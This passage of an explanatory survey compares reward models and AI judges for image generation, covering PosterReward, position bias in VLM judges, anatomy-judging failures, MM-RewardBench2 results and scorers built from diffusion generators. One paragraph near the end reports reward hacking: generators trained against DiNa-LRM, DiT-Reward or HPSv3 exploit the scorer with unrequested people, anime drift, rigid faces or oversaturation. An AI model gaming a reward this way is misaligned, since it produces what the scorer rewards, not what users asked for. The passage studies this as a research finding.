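| Both | 77.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |

With the same base model, accuracy on the harder posters rose from 34.1% to 85.0% once the training data included posters. This is strong evidence that the image encoder didn't cause the poster errors, since it must be able to pass on most of the information the task needs. HPDv3 has few examples of this kind because design makes up only 9.9% of it.

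The training poster pairs came from the same generators as the harder test, so the scorer might have learned those generators' quirks. That can't explain the 27-point gain on the easier posters, which came from other generators.

The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V. Each model compared the two posters in each pair twice, and the researchers kept a pair if at least five of the six verdicts agreed. When four human experts checked 1,000 of the pairs, they confirmed 78.6% of the labels, rejected 10.7% and disagreed among themselves about the rest. A stricter filter gave cleaner labels but left only 33,000 pairs, and the scorer trained on them was slightly less accurate.

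Writing an analysis of the image before scoring it made only a small difference to PosterReward's accuracy. In the full version, one model describes the image's technical quality, artifacts, lettering, match to the prompt and aesthetic value, and a second model reads the image, prompt and analysis and returns a score. A "Lite" version skips the analysis. The full version was more accurate than Lite by 2.8 points on the easier posters, 1.0 on the harder ones and 0.7 on HPDv3, but 0.9 points less accurate on MM-RewardBench2.

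### Judges that favour the first image

General-purpose models usually judge two images side by side, and the order can affect the answer. Lai and colleagues showed the models each pair of posters twice, once in each order. The last column shows the share of all answers in which the model chose the first image, calculated from their results for the harder posters. An unbiased judge would choose the first image 50% of the time.

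| Judge | Correct when the better poster came first | Correct when it came second | Average | Chose the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 98.7% | 14.2% | 56.4% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 28.8% | 62.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 68.6% | 75.2% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 89.8% | 75.9% | 82.9% | 57% |
| PosterReward-Pairwise | 84.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 50% |

Swapping the order of the two posters changed Qwen3-VL-Plus's accuracy by 84.5 points. If it always chose one of them, it must have chosen the first one in both orders for at least 84.5% of the pairs. PosterReward-Pairwise, the version of the scorer that compares two images, has almost no such bias because its makers put the better image first in half of the training examples.

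The bias varies too much to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. On the easier posters, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 83.1% accurate when the better poster came second and 75.6% accurate when it came first.

The usual safeguard is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order of the images swapped. Ban and colleagues did this when they used AI judges to compare their trained versions of FLUX.2-dev, and counted each order as a separate result. This cancels the position bias on average but pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a judge prefers generator A's image on merit in 40% of pairs and picks whichever image comes first in the other 60%. Over both orders, A wins 40% + 30% = 70% of the time, even though the judge never preferred B's image on merit.

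Swapping also becomes impractical with more images, since eight images have 40,320 possible orders. When Lai and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the best of eight posters, it tended to pick the first if that one was good enough, and its written reasoning mostly justified that choice. HPSv3 and the CLIP-based scorers avoid the problem because they score each image separately.

### Anatomy and other errors of perception

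A model can agree with people about which image is better but weigh the images' qualities differently. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. Each rater gave an overall preference and compared the images on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects.

People's overall preferences correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings did correlate strongly with object presence. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes correlated only weakly with one another. These differences may partly arise because one person rated all the attributes of an image pair, and someone who likes an image may rate everything about it more generously.

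The researchers then tested single attributes with images whose correct answers they knew. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body and bent the joints beyond their normal limits in half of the pictures, so guessing would score 50%. For composition, they checked whether models could correctly judge if one household object was above, below, left or right of another, as the prompt stated.

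| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Best model fine-tuned for these tasks | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The general models did no better than guessing on anatomy. They often labelled dynamic but possible poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. Fine-tuning raised performance almost to human level on composition but barely helped with anatomy.

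Parthasarathy and colleagues trace the failure to encoders trained on captions, much as *DRM* does, but one of their experiments suggests a different cause. When asked to state the joint angles before deciding, the models gave reasonable angles, but their accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. They apparently had usable information about the pose but failed to judge whether a body could hold it. The models tested all date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

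### All kinds of scorer on the same preferences

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) introduces MM-RewardBench2, for which experts labelled 1,000 pairs of outputs from recent models in each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. The researchers kept only pairs with a strong consensus. People score above 90% on these, so scorers have plenty of room to improve before human disagreement limits them.

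*Auto-Rubric as Reward* lists results on this benchmark and on HPDv3 for every main type of scorer:

| Scorer or judge | Type | HPDv3 | MM-RewardBench2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | CLIP, no preference training | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP-based scorer | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-based scorer | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| PickScore | CLIP-based scorer | 65.6% | 58.6% |
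| UnifiedReward | VLM scorer | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | VLM with score head | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | VLM that reasons in writing | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General model | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | General model | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a generated rubric | General model | 78.3% | 78.9% |

HPSv3 is 16.7 points less accurate on MM-RewardBench2 than on HPDv3, the largest drop in the table. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose less than two points. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so HPSv3's small lead over PickScore on MM-RewardBench2 could be due to chance. General models released since those in the table may do better still.

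The general models have two advantages here. They compare both images at once, while HPSv3 and the CLIP-based scorers rate each one separately, and many of the prompts test understanding more than taste. All judges do worst on pairs from WISE, a set of prompts that require world knowledge, with accuracy between 47% and 66%. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reaches 62.8% on the easiest of the five prompt sources but 50.9% on WISE.

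Even a broad benchmark may not predict which scorer works best with a particular generator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used several scorers to select images from four generators, then measured how well the chosen images followed their prompts. The paper's own scorer ranked first for all four, but the order of the others changed, and a scorer near the top for one generator could fall to the middle for another.

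### How a generator becomes a scorer

Generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress a picture into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 1024 by 1024 picture becomes a 128 by 128 grid with 16 numbers at each position, a twelfth as many values as the original. The part that generates images, a diffusion transformer, does all its denoising on latents rather than pixels.

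To build a scorer, researchers pass a finished image through the generator once. They ignore its output and take the numbers inside its layers, then train a score head to turn these into a score. Because the generator has learned to process noisy latents, they usually mix some noise into the image first:

noisy latent = (1 − t) × latent + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. If a latent value is 0.80 and the random noise value is 1.50, mixing them at t = 0.005 gives 0.80 after rounding, so the latent value barely changes. At t = 0.4, the image contributes 0.48 and the noise contributes 0.60, for a total of 1.08.

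Three papers use this approach with different settings. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer called DiNa-LRM. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger generator and very little noise.

| | DiNa-LRM | DRM | DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, first 12 layers | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without the last 3 layers | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, all 38 layers |
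| What the score head reads | Image and text features from 3 layers | Image features from the last remaining layer | Image features from 4 layers |
| Noise level in training | Random, from 0 to 1 | Random | 0.005 |
| Noise level when scoring | 0.4 | 0 for the accuracy below | 0.005 |
| What training changes | Score head and small added matrices in the generator | Score head and generator | Score head and generator |
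| Training pairs | About 0.8 million from HPDv3 | 1.4 million from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward | HPSv3's own mixture |
| Accuracy on HPDv3 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 77.6% |

DiNa-LRM's training also allows for the fact that noise hides differences between images. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with an older one, from Thurstone, and makes the predicted preference less certain as noise increases:

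P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(score A − score B) / √(2u)], where u = 2t² + 0.01

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50% and large gaps into values near 100%. For a score gap of 0.5, the predicted preference is almost 100% at t = 0, 73% at t = 0.4 and 62% at t = 0.8. Training therefore penalizes the model less for misjudging a pair obscured by heavy noise. Increasing the uncertainty with noise, instead of keeping it fixed, raised accuracy on HPDv2 from 78.7% to 82.1% and left accuracy on HPDv3 unchanged.

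Random noise can change an image's score from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times each at t = 0.4. On average, only 2.3% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, so the rankings were stable.

### Accuracy and cost against HPSv3

DiT-Reward scores 77.6% on HPDv3, 0.7 points above HPSv3, which is a small lead even on a test of 14,400 pairs. PosterReward, which is built on a VLM, scores 77.8%. So at around eight billion parameters, a generator has no clear advantage over a VLM as a base for a scorer.

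Yang and colleagues report that DiT-Reward beats HPSv3 on all four of their tests, but the result on Pick-a-Pic depends on which HPSv3 score is used. Yang and colleagues ran the released HPSv3 themselves and got 65.1%, below DiT-Reward's 66.7%, whereas HPSv3's makers had reported 72.8%. On DiNa-LRM's four tests, HPSv3 leads with an average of 74.8%, against 71.5% for DiNa-LRM. Combining features from three noise levels raises DiNa-LRM to 72.5%.

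Scorers built from smaller generators compare better with smaller VLMs. DRM is 7.7 points more accurate on HPDv3 than the two-billion-parameter version of HPSv3, although that version may have trained poorly. The size comparison also leaves out the generator's text encoders, which Yang and colleagues count as about five billion more parameters for the Large model.

The savings come from skipping the decoder. When the scorer and the generator in training use the same latents, the scorer can read the generator's output directly, without first turning it into pixels. Yang and colleagues timed this on 512 by 512 images:

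| Scorer | Input | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Pixels | 89 milliseconds | 16.0 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Latent | 54 milliseconds | 16.1 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Pixels | 154 milliseconds | 27.2 GB |

DiT-Reward is faster than HPSv3 only when it can read latents. For an image from an unrelated generator, it has to compress the pixels first and takes nearly three times as long.

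DiNa-LRM saves more memory and computation when training uses the scorer's gradients, because they no longer have to pass back through the decoder. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, one training step needs 51% less memory than with HPSv3, and the reward calculation takes 71% less computation.

A scorer that can score noisy latents can also guide an image before it is finished. DRM compares several candidates for the next step during generation and keeps the best one. With six candidates per step, the average HPSv3 score for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 8.95 to 9.49, while the time per image rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. *DRM* measured these gains only with other scorers, not with people.

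### Whether drawing detail helps in judging it

Intuitively, image generators should make good scorers. A generator must represent texture and structure to draw realistic skin or a coherent building, whereas CLIP only has to match images with captions.

Experiments with frozen generators support part of this. Yang and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large unchanged and trained only a score head of about 10 million parameters. This scorer reached 72.3% accuracy on HPDv3, compared with 63.5% for a CLIP-H model from the HPSv3 paper that was fully trained on similar data. The generator is several times larger than CLIP-H, so size may explain some of the gap, but its features clearly contain much information about what people like. The most useful features are in the middle and later layers. Accuracy using a single layer's features rose from 58.7% at the first layer to 72.0% at the 25th,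 then declined.

*DRM* shows that the generator's earlier training matters, not just its design. With 256-pixel images, the pretrained network reached 71.9% after one pass through the data, while the same network started from random values reached 63.0% after three. *DRM* didn't train a CLIP encoder of the same size for comparison, so this result doesn't show that learning to generate images is better preparation than learning to match captions.

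Two other results suggest that fine detail isn't why these scorers work. Noise hides faint, fine patterns before large shapes, so a scorer that relied on detail should lose accuracy quickly as noise increases. DRM's accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 73.0% at timestep 500, roughly halfway to pure noise. DiNa-LRM was most accurate at noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7 and did worse on nearly clean images. The generator may process moderately noisy inputs better, but judging most of the pairs evidently doesn't require the finest detail.

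Better generators also don't always make better scorers. Liu and colleagues built versions of DiNa-LRM from four generators. The one based on SDXL, the oldest, reached 74.9% on HPDv3, while the one based on FLUX.1-dev, whose pictures people generally prefer, reached only 72.6%. They suspect that larger generators spread the relevant information over more layers, and they lacked the resources to search for the best layers. Yang and colleagues did find that a larger generator from the same family made a much better scorer, with 77.6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against 71.5% for Medium.

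A scorer built from an image generator may also share the generator's weaknesses. For example, a generator may draw six fingers because it represents hands poorly, and a scorer built from it could then miss the same fault.

### Prompts, latents and the generator's own style

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with DiT-Reward and with HPSv3, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the images from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings across 18 points during training.

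| | Overall, rated by GPT-5 | Overall, rated by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained with HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained with DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

DiT-Reward did better than HPSv3 on visual quality, realism and richness of detail. On prompt match, HPSv3 led by about 0.1 points with both judges, mostly late in training. One likely reason is that DiT-Reward's score head uses only the image features, and Yang and colleagues suggest adding the text features. DiNa-LRM does use text features, but Liu and colleagues found that it still tends to favour an attractive image over a plainer one that follows the prompt more closely.

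Both scorers are also open to reward hacking. Late in training, the generator trained with DiNa-LRM added people the prompts didn't mention and drifted towards an anime style. With DiT-Reward, faces became rigid and frontal, colours grew muted and extra faces appeared. HPSv3 failed at about the same stage in that experiment, but with excessive saturation and contrast.

DiNa-LRM can directly score only generators that share its latents. Liu and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and successfully used it to train the Large version, which has the same latents. A generator with a different VAE would need a new scorer or the slower route through pixels. A scorer that reads only latents may also miss small flaws that appear once the VAE decodes them into pixels.

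A scorer built from Stable Diffusion might also favour pictures that look like Stable Diffusion's, but none of the three papers tests for this. A researcher could check using pairs in which one image comes from the scorer's own generator. If the scorer wrongly chose that image much more often than it wrongly rejected it, and HPSv3 showed no such pattern on the same pairs, the scorer would be favouring its generator's style.
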